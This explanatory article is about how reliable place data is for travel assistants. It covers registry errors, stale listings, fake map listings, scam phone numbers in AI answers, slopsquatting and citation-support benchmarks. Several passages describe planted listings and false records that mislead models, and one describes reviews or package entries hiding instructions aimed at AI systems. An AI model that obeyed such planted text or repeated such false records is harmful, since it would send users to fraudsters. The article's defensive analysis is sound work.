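Closed places may be a bigger problem than junk. Before Overture added its first 350,000 or so places from BrightQuery, Popovic and colleagues estimated that 57% of them were open, 31% closed and 12% junk. A perfect existence score would have removed only the junk, leaving about one closed place for every two open ones. These figures come from one early batch of American shops and restaurants, so they may not apply to the millions of BrightQuery places that Overture has added since.

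Popovic and colleagues also found errors by plotting every place on a map and colouring each one by confidence. The map showed 348 Indian car manufacturers in Africa and a rectangle of low-scoring game publishers around a town called Dansville. Errors like these can look plausible individually and become obvious only when many are seen together.

Commercial registries have similar problems. SafeGraph's *November-2025 Release Notes* (2025) report that the company removed 208,000 fake, closed or duplicate places from its US data in a single update.

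### A hotel in three places

A sample record in Overture Maps' schema reference shows how badly an entry's fields can disagree. The record was in the March 2026 copy, and Overture was still using it in May. The September release removed one of its fields, which made its format obsolete.

The record's Japanese name is Super Hotel Beppu Ekimae. Beppu is a hot spring city on the southern island of Kyushu, and "ekimae" means "in front of the station". The address is in Yokote, in Akita Prefecture, about 1,050 km to the northeast. The coordinates are in Antarctica, more than 13,000 km from either city. The record still has the status "open" and a confidence of 0.73.

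| Check | What the fields contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Country code and coordinates | Japan; a point in Antarctica | Conflict |
| Address and coordinates | Yokote; a point in Antarctica | Conflict |
| Name and address | Beppu; Yokote, with a Yokote postcode | Conflict |
| Name and website | Beppu; the hotel chain's page for Beppu | Agree |
| Name and phone number | Beppu; Beppu's area code, 0977 | Agree |
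| Number of suppliers | One, Meta | No second source |

A real hotel in Beppu is most likely listed with the wrong address and coordinates. However, the name, website and phone number all come from the same Meta record, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The hotel chain's own website would settle the question.

Software that checked only the name, type, status and confidence could accept this record and send a traveller to Akita. A rule requiring coordinates near Beppu would reject it, and the assistant might leave out a real hotel. It is better to compare the fields first and consult another source if they conflict.

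The coordinates are probably a software artefact. Web maps divide the world into square tiles, and this point falls exactly on a corner where tiles meet, 21/256 of the way across the standard web map and 7/8 of the way down. A real hotel would almost never be at such a point.

The score and the status are both less contradictory than they look. The score matches the one Meta supplied to 16 decimal places, and it concerns only whether the hotel exists. The status was probably a default. Overture set every place to "open" when it introduced the field, according to Overture Maps' *2025-09-24 release notes* (2025), and "open" remained the default until May 2026.

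The sample doesn't show how common such errors are. Other samples in the reference also come from the edges of the map, including one at 82° south and almost exactly 180° west. Overture's software may have taken the first record from each file after sorting by location, which would make misplaced entries more likely to appear as samples.

Overture now runs the table's first check itself. Overture Maps' *2026-06-17 release notes* (2026) announce a filter that removes any place whose coordinates are outside the country in its record, and report far fewer places in the ocean. The filter should have removed the Beppu record. It would have missed the record if the coordinates had been in Yokote, because both cities are in Japan, so builders still need to compare the name, address and position within a country.

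### How fast an entry ages

Even a perfect entry goes out of date. Overture Maps' *Keeping Overture Places Fresh with Combined Signals* (2026) puts the share of businesses that open, close or move each year at one in four. If every entry had a 25% chance of becoming wrong each year, the share wrong after *t* years without a check would be

1 − 0.75^t

The estimate that half of the entries would be wrong after about 2.4 years is too pessimistic for most registries, because the 25% annual change behind it includes openings. A new business may be missing from the registry, but it doesn't make an existing entry false. If 10% of businesses open, 10% close and 5% move each year (an assumed split), only 15% of existing entries go wrong each year.

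| Time since the last check | Wrong at 25% a year | Wrong at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 1% |
| 6 months | 13% | 8% |
| 1 year | 25% | 15% |
| 2 years | 44% | 28% |
| 3 years | 58% | 39% |
| 5 years | 76% | 56% |

The 25% column is a rough upper bound for an average business. The formula assumes a constant risk, but long-established businesses probably close less often than new ones, so records of the surviving businesses should go out of date more slowly than the table suggests. A move across the street also does less harm than a closure. But the rate for pop-up shops and other short-lived businesses could easily exceed 25%. Overture gives no source for its figure, which appears in a post inviting companies to contribute data. The figure doesn't apply to mountains or lakes.

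The table can still help set a schedule for rechecking entries. To keep the chance that a business entry has become wrong below 5%, software would have to recheck it within about 65 days at the higher rate or 115 days at the lower one. Google recommends refreshing stored place IDs at 12 months, by which time between 15% and 25% of business entries could be wrong.

A record's age should be measured from when somebody last had evidence about the place, which may be long before the registry published its latest file. The record for the hotel in Beppu, Japan, has an update time of 07:00 UTC on 30 June 2025, which was midnight in California, where Meta is based. That looks more like the time of a bulk export than the time somebody checked the hotel.

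Outdated entries cause errors even among high-scoring places. *Overture Maps first dataset release*, a discussion on OpenStreetMap's community forum, summarises an early check of Overture's data in which 95% of places scoring 0.9 or higher were correct. Most of the incorrect places in the check were out of date.

### Signs of activity

Overture Maps can't feasibly check 90 million places by phone every two months, so it looks for signs that a business is active. Meta, TomTom, Tripadvisor and Uber contribute what it calls "heartbeat" signals, which are anonymised totals of foot traffic and of online and offline interactions with a business. By the end of June 2026, Overture had used these signals to refresh the operating status of 8.5 million places in the United States. Overture Maps' *2026-08-19 release notes* (2026) add that another 1.64 million places had gained the status "open".

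Before the May 2026 release, a status of "open" in Overture could simply mean that nobody had entered anything else. Since then, Overture has filled in the status only where it receives evidence, and a blank means unknown. A builder with a local copy from before May should replace it. Overture keeps only about two months of releases online, so anyone who wants to know when a status changed has to use the change logs or save the earlier values.

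A month without signals is stronger evidence of closure for a busy place than for a quiet one. If an open cafe produces an average of λ signals a month, arriving at random, the chance of a month with none is e^(−λ). For a cafe that averages ten signals a month, that is about 1 in 22,000. For one that averages a signal every two months, it is 61%. If each cafe already had a 25% chance of having closed, a month without signals would raise that chance to over 99.9% for the busy cafe but only 35% for the quiet one. Treating a lack of signals as closure would therefore cause the most errors for village cafes and for businesses whose customers don't use these companies' apps.

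Activity can also make a closed place look open, since people may keep visiting an address after a new shop has replaced the old one. Online interest is even weaker evidence, because people can be just as interested in an invented place such as Weldborough Hot Springs.

Business owners know best whether their businesses are open, but Popovic and colleagues report that unverified third-party data often overwrites updates that owners have verified. Overture plans to collect dated corrections from owners through its members' services, such as Bing Places. Until that works, a recent notice on a business's own website should outweigh the status listed in a registry.

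### When a map record and a satellite image disagree

A satellite image would have exposed several of the errors above by showing sea at Sandy Island, fields at Argleton and ice at the Beppu hotel's coordinates. But a model given both an image and a false map record may follow the record instead of the image.

*GeoArbiter* (Li, 2026) tested three small open models that can read images. In the first test, the models looked at 28,087 satellite images and chose each site's main use from four options. Adding nearby OpenStreetMap records raised accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The records helped most with places such as schools, petrol stations and places of worship, which are hard to identify from above. When the records changed a model's answer, they corrected a mistake in 72–77% of cases and introduced one in 10–11%.

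The second test had 1,069 yes-or-no questions about 400 images. For some of them, Li invented a map record for a feature, such as a helipad, that a person had confirmed was absent. The table shows how often the models correctly answered that the feature wasn't there:

| | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 88.8% | 75.8% | 87.8% |
| Invented record added | 72.0% | 62.3% | 36.8% |
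| Record, with an instruction to trust the image | 76.3% | 70.0% | 42.5% |
| Record, with an instruction to trust the database | 81.0% | 71.3% | 41.0% |
| Records of visible structures removed | 93.3% | 90.5% | 91.3% |

A single false record was enough to change LLaVA-OneVision from usually right to usually wrong. None of the six instructions Li tried fully restored accuracy. Oddly, Qwen and InternVL3 accepted false records less often when told to trust the database than when told to trust the image. They also got worse at recognising features that were really there, so the instruction to trust the database seems to have made them answer "no" more often in general.

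Li's solution is to decide in advance which source can settle each kind of claim. Software removes map records of things an image can show, such as roads, runways and lakes, and keeps records of names and functions, such as "school" or "shop". The remaining 11% of records preserve about 85% of the accuracy gain from the first test.

The last row of the table makes this method look somewhat better than it is. Most of the invented records described visible structures, so the filter deleted them before they could mislead the models. Car parks got through because OpenStreetMap groups them with schools and restaurants, and invented car parks still misled the models in 83–92% of cases. An invented cafe would also pass the filter, and nobody could disprove it from the image.

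For existence claims, this suggests that ordinary software should resolve conflicts before the model writes its answer. If a record's coordinates are in Antarctica and its country is Japan, the software should remove the coordinates instead of passing them on with a warning. The accuracy figures may not hold for today's best models, which are far larger than the three Li tested. Because the records were invented, the results show how easily a model is misled but not how often real maps are wrong.

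Images are much less useful for detecting closures, because a building can look the same from above for decades while restaurants open and close inside it. Li compared satellite pictures from 2002–2017 with later maps and found that 94% of the features added to the map after a picture was taken were already visible in it. Only about one scene in 22 showed new construction, so differences between the map and the image came mostly from volunteers adding things that already existed. The temperature maps that seemed to confirm Sandy Island also came from satellites, so any image used as a check should be the original picture, without a layer that marks in advance where the land is.

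## Listings and web pages planted to deceive

Some false entries are meant to deceive, unlike the false Weldborough article and the charting of Sandy Island. Comparing the fields of a deliberately false entry is less useful, because its writer can choose a name, type, address and phone number that agree with each other.

| False entry | Who gains | What happens if an assistant trusts it |
|---|---|---|
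| Copyright trap on a map | A mapmaker looking for plagiarists | It confirms a town or street that isn't there |
| Fake listing for a tradesperson | The tradesperson, or a firm that sells customer enquiries | It recommends a local business with nobody at the address |
| Hijacked listing for a real restaurant or hotel | A middleman who charges commission | It confirms the right place but passes on the wrong booking link |
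| False phone number for a real company | A fraudster posing as customer service | It names the right company but connects the user to the fraudster |
| Entry under a name that models tend to invent | Whoever registers the name | It confirms the model's own mistake |

### Mapmakers' traps

In the 1920s Otto G. Lindberg, founder of the American map company General Drafting, and his assistant Ernest Alpers scrambled their initials into "Agloe". They put the name on a map at a dirt-road junction in the Catskill Mountains of New York. It was a copyright trap, a false detail that should appear on a competitor's map only if the competitor copied it.

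In 1930 a new company called Agloe Lodge Farms bought a fishing lodge nearby and renamed it Agloe Lodge. According to the cartographer Frank Brown, who told the story in 2002, General Drafting complained when Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map. Rand McNally replied that the name came from county records, which showed a business called Agloe at the spot. Brown said the business was a general store, but longtime residents say there was only ever the lodge. The family that sold the land for $1 suspected the buyer was a front for Rand McNally.

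Agloe stayed on maps into the 1990s and appeared briefly on Google Maps. In 2014 USGS added it to GNIS, the US government's gazetteer, as "Agloe (Not Official)", so software that ignored the text in brackets would have found a match. Whether that match is an error depends on the claim being checked, because there was an Agloe Lodge, but the county's record of that business was not evidence of a hamlet.

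Publishers rarely admit to setting traps, so nobody knows how many are still in use. A trap can also hide a real place. A 2002 street atlas labelled Dickinson Street in Manchester "Philpott St", so a search of the atlas for the real name would have failed. In the United States, traps have had less legal value since 1992, when a federal court in New York ruled that copyright doesn't protect false facts presented as true.

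Traps probably do travellers little harm, because mapmakers tend to put them where few people go. They can even help a builder, since two maps with the same trap almost certainly come from a common source.

### Fake listings on Google Maps

The main measurement of fake business listings, *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017), is old. It covers more than 100,000 listings that appeared on the map between June 2014 and September 2015 and that Google suspended for abuse. Google supplied the data and employed four of the seven researchers.

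At least 40% of the suspended listings were for trades that visit the customer, such as locksmiths and plumbers. These businesses don't need a shop, so one operator could list false locations across a city, each with a seemingly local phone number. A typical abusive locksmith quoted a low price by phone and demanded much more after finishing the job.

At least another 13% were for places that customers visit, mostly restaurants and hotels, and many of these places were real. Someone had tricked the owner into giving up control of the listing, then linked it to a booking site that took a commission. An existence check would correctly confirm such a restaurant, and the diner would usually get a meal there, but the restaurant would pay the commission.

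In the United States, abusive listings made up less than 0.4% of all listings on an average day and received 0.5% of impressions (appearances in search results). Among locksmiths, they made up 42.7% of listings but received only 11.1% of impressions, presumably because Google ranked many of them low. An assistant that picked three locksmiths at random from an unranked copy of the map would have included at least one abusive listing about 81% of the time, compared with about 30% if it had picked in proportion to impressions. A builder should therefore estimate the rate of abusive listings separately for each kind of business, and shouldn't assume that a local copy of a map is as safe as the ranked search results.

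Grundman and Thomas (2017) announced the study for Google in *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps*, writing that fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings. Blumenthals (2017), a blog about local search, objected that the figure includes only listings Google caught. The objection is sound, and the paper says the researchers couldn't estimate how many abusive listings Google had missed. The 0.5% is better read as a minimum for that period.

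Google's recent numbers are much larger but harder to interpret. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google removed more than 13 million fake business profiles in 2025 and blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits. The post doesn't include figures for how many of those profiles the public saw, how long they lasted or how many fake profiles Google missed, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

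Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* describes a group that impersonated real locksmiths, took over unclaimed business profiles, and overcharged customers. Google removed more than 10,000 of the group's listings and filed a lawsuit. Heise's *Google Maps* reports that the defendant in the 2025 case is a man from Maryland, whom Google accuses of working with others to create fake profiles that collected callers' data.

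Google's earlier lawsuit, announced in *We're taking legal action to stop fake review scams*, concerned more than 350 fake profiles with over 14,000 fake reviews, about 40 per profile. A few dozen good reviews are therefore weak evidence that a business is real.

### Fraudulent phone numbers in AI answers

A fraudster can also plant a false phone number for a real company on ordinary web pages instead of in a map listing. Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice and searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number. He called the number highlighted in the AI Overview, the AI-written summary Google shows with some search results. The person who answered knew the shuttle prices and pickup points, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two fraudulent charges appeared on his card the next day, though he later got the money back.

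The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes a test in which the reporter and a search analyst, Mike Blumenthal, found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for Disney's cruise line and for Princess, which belongs to a different company. Software could catch this by checking whether a number is listed for several unrelated companies. It shouldn't reject every shared number, because Huang and colleagues found that the most widely shared numbers on Google Maps belonged mainly to legitimate chains.

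Other users have reported similar cases. Android Authority describes a scam number in an AI Overview about correcting a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* covers a customer of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service, who reached a fake agent asking for money. Swiggy Instamart has no phone support, so the correct answer was that there is no number to call. The problem was still being reported in March 2026, when Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* relayed a Wired report that the false numbers probably come from low-profile websites. These individual reports all involve false phone numbers, not street addresses, and don't show how often this happens.

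A single web page may be enough to mislead an assistant. In February 2026 a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews soon repeated them, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

Wrong phone numbers can also come from AI errors rather than deliberate deception. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes a man who got voicemails about erratic drivers because an AI Overview had given his number as a police line. His wife, a researcher named Mitchell, concluded that the AI had made it up, since the number appeared nowhere else online. Checking the police department's own website would catch both planted and made-up numbers.

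Google told the Post that AI Overviews effectively direct people to official numbers for common searches, and that it was working on rarer ones. Blumenthal and another search specialist, Lily Ray, want Google to take business numbers only from its databases of vetted information. That would have protected Rivlin if the database had the right number. It would also give fraudsters more reason to attack the database, which they already do through fake profiles and edits.

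### Registering a name that models invent

If models keep recommending the same nonexistent place, somebody could create a listing under that name. A lookup meant to catch the error would then return the listing as apparent evidence that the place exists.

This already happens with software. Programmers download packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI and npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Models sometimes generate instructions to install packages that don't exist, so an attacker can upload malware under one of those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

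In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Together the models invented 205,474 different package names.

An attacker needs an invented name that will come up again. Researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented software packages and ran each one ten more times. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that 43% of the invented names came back every time. The team's own summary, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), rounds this to about 45% and adds that about 60% came back at least once. Most invented names therefore came back either every time or not at all, and an attacker can find the recurring ones by repeating the same prompt.

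Newer models still invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models in April 2026 and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%). At least one of those packages contained malware, but another was an empty placeholder whose publisher said it was only reserving the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

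Churilov's list of names that all the models share was accidentally public for six months. The names on it were registered no more often than unpublished names, but the study was too small to detect anything but a large increase.

In its June 2026 report *Phantom Squatting*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes asking two small models about 913 brands. The models produced 2.1 million web addresses, of which the team confirmed 13,229 (about 0.6%) as malicious. About 250,000 invented domains were still available to register. In some cases the team had flagged a domain 18 to 51 days before an attacker registered it. Attackers might have guessed the same addresses themselves, though, so the timing doesn't prove that they consulted a model. The prompts were designed to provoke inventions, and the company sells protection against the threat, so 0.6% is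 a poor guide to ordinary use.

Nobody appears to have documented how often models repeat an invented place name, or whether anyone has created a listing to match one. A builder could measure the repetition by asking several models the same travel questions ten times each, and could then watch the registries for the names that recur, without publishing those names.

Planting a fake place would be harder in some ways than planting a malicious software package, because a package can do damage as soon as a programmer installs it, while a fake canyon does none until somebody travels or pays. But a fake attraction could take bookings online without having any premises, and volunteer-run registries don't verify listings by mailing a postcard to the address.

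In the earlier example, about one in 860 confirmed places was invented. If somebody also registered 1% of the invented names, as happened with packages, the figure would be about one in 430. That is still rare, but the additional cases could include names registered to take the user's money.

A new entry under an invented name can also be genuine. Willison (2025) describes how ChatGPT repeatedly generated false claims that the music service Soundslice could import guitar tabs typed as plain text. So many users tried it that the company built the feature. A real spa could similarly open in Weldborough because people kept looking for one there, and an assistant would then be right to recommend it.

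### Defences, and what they cost honest businesses

A builder should start with registries that verify a business by post, by a visit or through a licence. Google's checks stopped about 85% of the abusive registrations it detected in 2014–15 before they reached the map. But a postcard shows only that somebody can collect mail at an address, and many abusive operators rented mailboxes or moved the listing after passing the check. UC San Diego's *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* says that Google later banned bulk registration at most addresses and required new checks when a listing moved implausibly far. Visits and licences are stronger evidence, but visits are expensive and many trades don't need a licence.

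Postal checks make honest new businesses wait for a postcard, and they work badly in places without formal addresses, such as Dubai. Stricter rules can also penalize legitimate firms that share a building. At addresses with 11 to 100 listings, about two thirds of the listings were legitimate.

How strictly to check listings depends on the trade. In the US data, 67% of abusive listings had changed ZIP code after verification, compared with 9% of active ones. Because abuse was rare overall, about 97% of businesses that had moved would still have been honest, but among locksmiths that had moved, only about 14% would have been. Extra checks on every business that moves would mostly inconvenience honest owners, but they make sense for locksmiths.

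The next defence is to require two independent sources. Several web pages that repeat one phone number don't qualify, because the same fraudster may have written them all. For contact details, one source should be the company's own website, and the software should take that site's address from a registry instead of having the model generate it.

Requiring two independent registries to list a business can exclude most new ones. If each registry lists 95% of established cafes, about 90% of those cafes are in both. If each lists 30% of cafes opened in the past month, 9% are in both, and the assistant would ignore the other 91%. It is fairer to require the second source only when the user would pay in advance, share personal data or travel far.

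The assistant should distrust new entries with little history. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a two-step detector for invented software packages. Half of the names it flagged already existed in the registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These passed the first step, which checks whether a name exists, but the second step caught them using features of the name and the package's registry record. For a place, the equivalent record would include the entry's age, its past edits and whether other sources mention it.

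An assistant that ignored listings for their first nine days would also have avoided about half of the abusive listings in the 2017 study, because half were gone within 8.6 days. The nine-day wait should restart when a listing's phone number, website or owner changes, since fraudsters also take over old profiles.

Honest businesses also start with little history. If 10% of businesses open each year, about 0.8% are less than a month old at any time. Even if all the abusive listings Google caught (up to 0.4% of the total) were that new, about two thirds of the listings held back by a rule excluding those under 30 days old would be honest. An assistant can reduce the harm to new businesses by mentioning a new cafe, for example, and saying that its listing is recent.

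Software should treat the text of listings and reviews as data, never as instructions. A review could contain a sentence telling AI systems to recommend one business or warn people away from another. Forkast describes research on a related attack, in which someone registers a name that coding assistants tend to invent and hides instructions for them in the entry.

Models don't reliably obey warnings that text is untrusted, as Li's tests with false map records showed, so labelling it isn't enough. It is safer to pass the model only the fields it needs, and to limit the step that reads reviews to returning a summary, so that it can't book, pay or send messages. This barely affects honest businesses, since an owner's note that the entrance is round the back can still reach the user as information. But these measures don't stop false facts such as a fraudulent phone number, so the assistant still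 has to check the number against the company's own website.

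## Making the pointer support the sentence

An assistant that has found a genuine entry can still attach the wrong link, or attach the right link to a sentence the entry doesn't support. Software therefore has to check the finished answer as well as the registry.

### Four tests

A pointer should pass four tests, in this order:

1. It resolves.
2. It leads to the place named in the sentence.
3. The entry supports the sentence's claims about that place.
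4. The model used the entry to write the sentence.

Here is a recommendation that fails at each test. Rosa's is an imaginary cafe.

| Recommendation | Pointer | Fails because |
|---|---|---|
| "Swim at Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs" | A web address that the model made up | The page doesn't exist, although the springs do |
| "Soak in Weldborough Hot Springs" | The Weldborough Hotel's map listing | The link works but leads to a hotel |
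| "Rosa's is a quiet place to read" | Rosa's own listing, with its address and hours | Nothing in the listing is about noise |
| "Rosa's opens on Sundays" | Rosa's own listing, which includes Sunday hours | The model remembered the hours from an old web page and added the link afterwards |

A user who followed the last link would find nothing wrong until Rosa's stopped opening on Sundays. The listing would then change, but the model's memory would still contain the old hours.

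Made-up web addresses are common enough to check for. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of addresses were fabricated. It also notes that benchmarks for research assistants usually test whether a source supports a claim, but not whether its address exists.

Ordinary software can run the first two tests by repeating the checks on name, type and location that it used to match the entry. The third requires a person or another model to compare the sentence with the entry. Nobody can settle the fourth by reading the answer, because an answer written from memory can look identical to one written from the entry.

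### What Google's service returns

Google sells a service that connects its Gemini models to a database of more than 250 million places. *Grounding with Google Maps*, part of the documentation for Google's app-building platform Firebase, explains how it works. The app sends the user's question with the Maps tool switched on. If the model determines that map data would help, the service searches Google Maps and the model writes an answer from the results.

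The answer comes with a `groundingMetadata` block, which contains two main lists. `groundingChunks` holds the sources, each with a title, a link and a place ID (which the app may store). Each item in `groundingSupports` gives a span of the answer and the positions in `groundingChunks` of the sources that support it.

The model can also answer without using the tool. The block is then missing, and the app should treat every place in the answer as unchecked.

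This Python function lists the Maps sources for each sentence of an answer:

```python
def sources_by_sentence(candidate, sentences):
    meta = candidate.get("groundingMetadata") or {}
    chunks = meta.get("groundingChunks", [])
    found = {s: [] for s in sentences}
    for support in meta.get("groundingSupports", []):
        span = support["segment"]["text"]
        for i in support.get("groundingChunkIndices", []):
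            place = chunks[i].get("maps")
            if place:
                for s in sentences:
                    if s in span:
                        found[s].append(
                            (place["title"], place["placeId"], place["uri"]))
    return found
```

An empty list means no Maps source covers the whole sentence. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives a sample answer about a restaurant called The Italian Place. The first sentence, about children and takeout, has a source, but no span covers the second, which gives a rating of 4.2 stars from 411 reviews. The app could delete the second sentence or look up the rating separately. If it put one link under both sentences, users would assume the link supported both.

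The function also returns titles, which the software should compare with the place in the sentence. Firebase's sample answer describes a restaurant called CanteenM, but the source's title is "Heaven on 7th Marketplace". The restaurant may be inside the marketplace, or one of the names may be out of date, but the response doesn't show which. In Google Cloud's sample, The Italian Place and another restaurant, Hank's Pasta Bar, have different place IDs but the same link, so at least one of the links must be wrong.

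These examples come from developer documentation, so they don't show how often the live service makes such mistakes. They do show what to look for: a title that doesn't match the sentence, and one link shared by two places. A listed span records only which source the service connected to the text, not whether that source supports it. Where a claim matters, the software should fetch the entry and compare the relevant field with the claim.

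Google charges for each Maps query, and one question can produce several. In Google Cloud's examples, a search for sushi near a hotel could take three queries, and finding the distance from the hotel to "the airport" could take four, because New York has three airports. A builder should compare the total charge for a question with the earlier break-even price of about 2 cents for a nearby cafe.

### Google's display rules

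An app that shows these answers must also show their sources, immediately after the text they support. Users must be able to view the sources within one interaction, so the app can collapse the list behind a single tap. Each source needs its title, its link and a credit to "Google Maps", which the app must not translate or restyle freely.

Voice assistants have looser rules. The app must keep a word-for-word transcript of the conversation, including sources, on a companion screen. It must also tell users that answers may include information from Google Maps, either on a screen each time it uses the service or aloud at the first such answer and at least every six months after that. A driver who hears a recommendation may therefore have no pointer to check until the car has stopped, so a voice assistant should say aloud when it couldn't confirm a place.

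Google warns that grounded results "might differ from actual conditions of the road or venue", and Firebase's rules prohibit using the service for high-risk activities such as emergency response. A working link to a mountain hut does not guarantee that the hut is open or that the track to it is passable.

### A real cafe that may not be quiet

A listing can prove that a cafe exists without supporting the reason for recommending it. Take the sentence "Rosa's is a quiet cafe near the station with wifi, open until nine." It makes five claims, and they need different evidence:

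| Claim | What could support it |
|---|---|
| Rosa's is a cafe | The listing's name, type and status |
| It is near the station | The coordinates of both places |
| It has wifi | The wifi field |
| It is open until nine | The hours field, if recent |
| It is quiet | Several visitors' reviews |

Google's sample list of the place properties its models can use includes wifi, opening hours and live music, but not noise. Google suggests getting information about noise from reviews, by asking, for example, what customers think of the noise level. A source link can lead to a single review instead of the place's main page, so the assistant can cite the evidence directly.

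A review is one person's account of one visit. Two reviews can support the sentence "Two reviewers called it quiet", but "It is quiet" is a broader claim that could be wrong at lunchtime. The more cautious sentence is hardly longer, and it also shows the user what kind of evidence the assistant has.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually measure support with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that have a supporting one.

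Suppose an answer makes ten claims about three cafes. Eight of the claims have one link each, and six of those links support their claims. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

Both numbers are necessary because either can improve while the answer gets no better. If the assistant deletes the two bad links, precision rises to 100%, but four claims still have no support. If it instead keeps them and adds ten correct links to the cafes' names, precision rises to 16/18, or 89%, with the same four claims unsupported. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) warn in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that citations for trivial statements distort the average in this way.

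Automated versions of the two measures come from ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, according to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026). They use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) instead defines recall as the share of a list of expected citations that the system finds. An answer can then lose marks for citing a good source that isn't on the list, so recall figures from different papers may not be comparable.

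### Do cited reviews support travel recommendations?

In *TRACE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this question. They used GPT-5.4 mini to write 10,000 conversations between an imaginary traveller and an assistant, based on 34,208 Yelp reviews of 2,400 restaurants, hotels and attractions in eight American cities. The traveller gives preferences and rejects some suggestions. Fourteen systems took the assistant's role, choosing from eight candidates in the main test. All the candidates came from Yelp, so the benchmark tests how systems choose and describe places, not whether they check that the places exist.

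There are 25 measures, and the main ones for citations are:

- quote accuracy (G), the share of quotations that closely match the cited review
- citation density (D), the share of the response that consists of quotations from cited reviews
- coverage (C), the share of mentions of features such as parking or wifi that have a citation within 80 characters
- entailment, the share of claims that a separate model judges to follow from the reviews

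A response with no quotations gets a perfect score for quote accuracy, because none of its quotations are wrong. The researchers therefore also calculate a combined score:

G × min(1, D/0.05) × (0.5 + 0.5C)

With perfect quotations, a density of 2% and coverage of 50%, the score is 1 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30. The score is zero if there are no quotations.

The systems that searched by keyword or by meaning filled in fixed templates with text from reviews. The language models wrote their own prose, and did much better at choosing the place but much worse on entailment:

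| System | Correct first choice | Quote accuracy | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 25.7% | 99.8% | 19.3% |
| Search by meaning | 24.3% | 99.7% | 16.8% |
| Language model | 53.3% | 98.1% | 3.8% |
| Language model required to quote reviews | 38.1% | 99.4% | 3.3% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low entailment scores to the text around the quotations. A model might accurately quote a reviewer who loved the gnocchi, then add that the restaurant is ideal for a quiet anniversary, even though the reviewer never mentioned noise or anniversaries.

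This is probably a real weakness, but 3% is far too low to be the true share of supported claims. The researchers sorted the sentences in 192 responses by type, and about half the sentences from the system required to quote contained a quotation. If nearly all the quotations were genuine, the judging model must have rejected most of these sentences too. Some of the sentences without quotations were remarks such as "here are two options", which no review could support.

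The paper gives three more possible reasons: the judging model was trained on formal text rather than chatty reviews, it scored whole sentences instead of single claims, and its cut-off may have been strict. The cut-off seems unlikely to matter much, because moving it between 0.3 and 0.7 hardly changed the scores in a small test.

Five human annotators checked 90 responses from three of the systems and gave much higher marks. By majority vote, they judged that the reviews supported 77% of the language model's quotations and 97% of those from the version required to quote. They also recorded an irrelevant citation in 61.1% of responses and a wrong place in 32.2%. "Wrong place" included describing one restaurant with another's reviews, which a check on the place ID would catch. The 61.1% is hard to reconcile with the high marks for individual quotations, and the annotators often disagreed about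 which errors a response contained, so neither error rate is precise.

### How often citations fail elsewhere

Most other measurements concern news, trivia or research reports, but they suggest that unsupported citations are common. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy errors in 20% (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*).

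Google's AI Overviews are also correct more often than they are fully supported by their sources. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3. About 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and had support for every claim. The cited sources supported 67% of individual claims, and an overview made about three claims on average, so most overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

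A newer model didn't fix this. On 158 questions that Oumi ran with both Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

The 67% may be too low, because Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and support might appear elsewhere on the page. Oumi also used its own model as the judge and checked that model by hand on only 25 correct overviews. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the benchmark's answers were wrong.

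One of the errors concerned a real place, Bob Marley's home. Asked when it became a museum, the overview answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald, reports that of the overview's three sources, a Facebook post by Marley's daughter had no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years. All three were about the right museum, so a check of the place alone would have passed them.

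Citation accuracy varies widely among assistants that write long research reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2025 benchmark on which it ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

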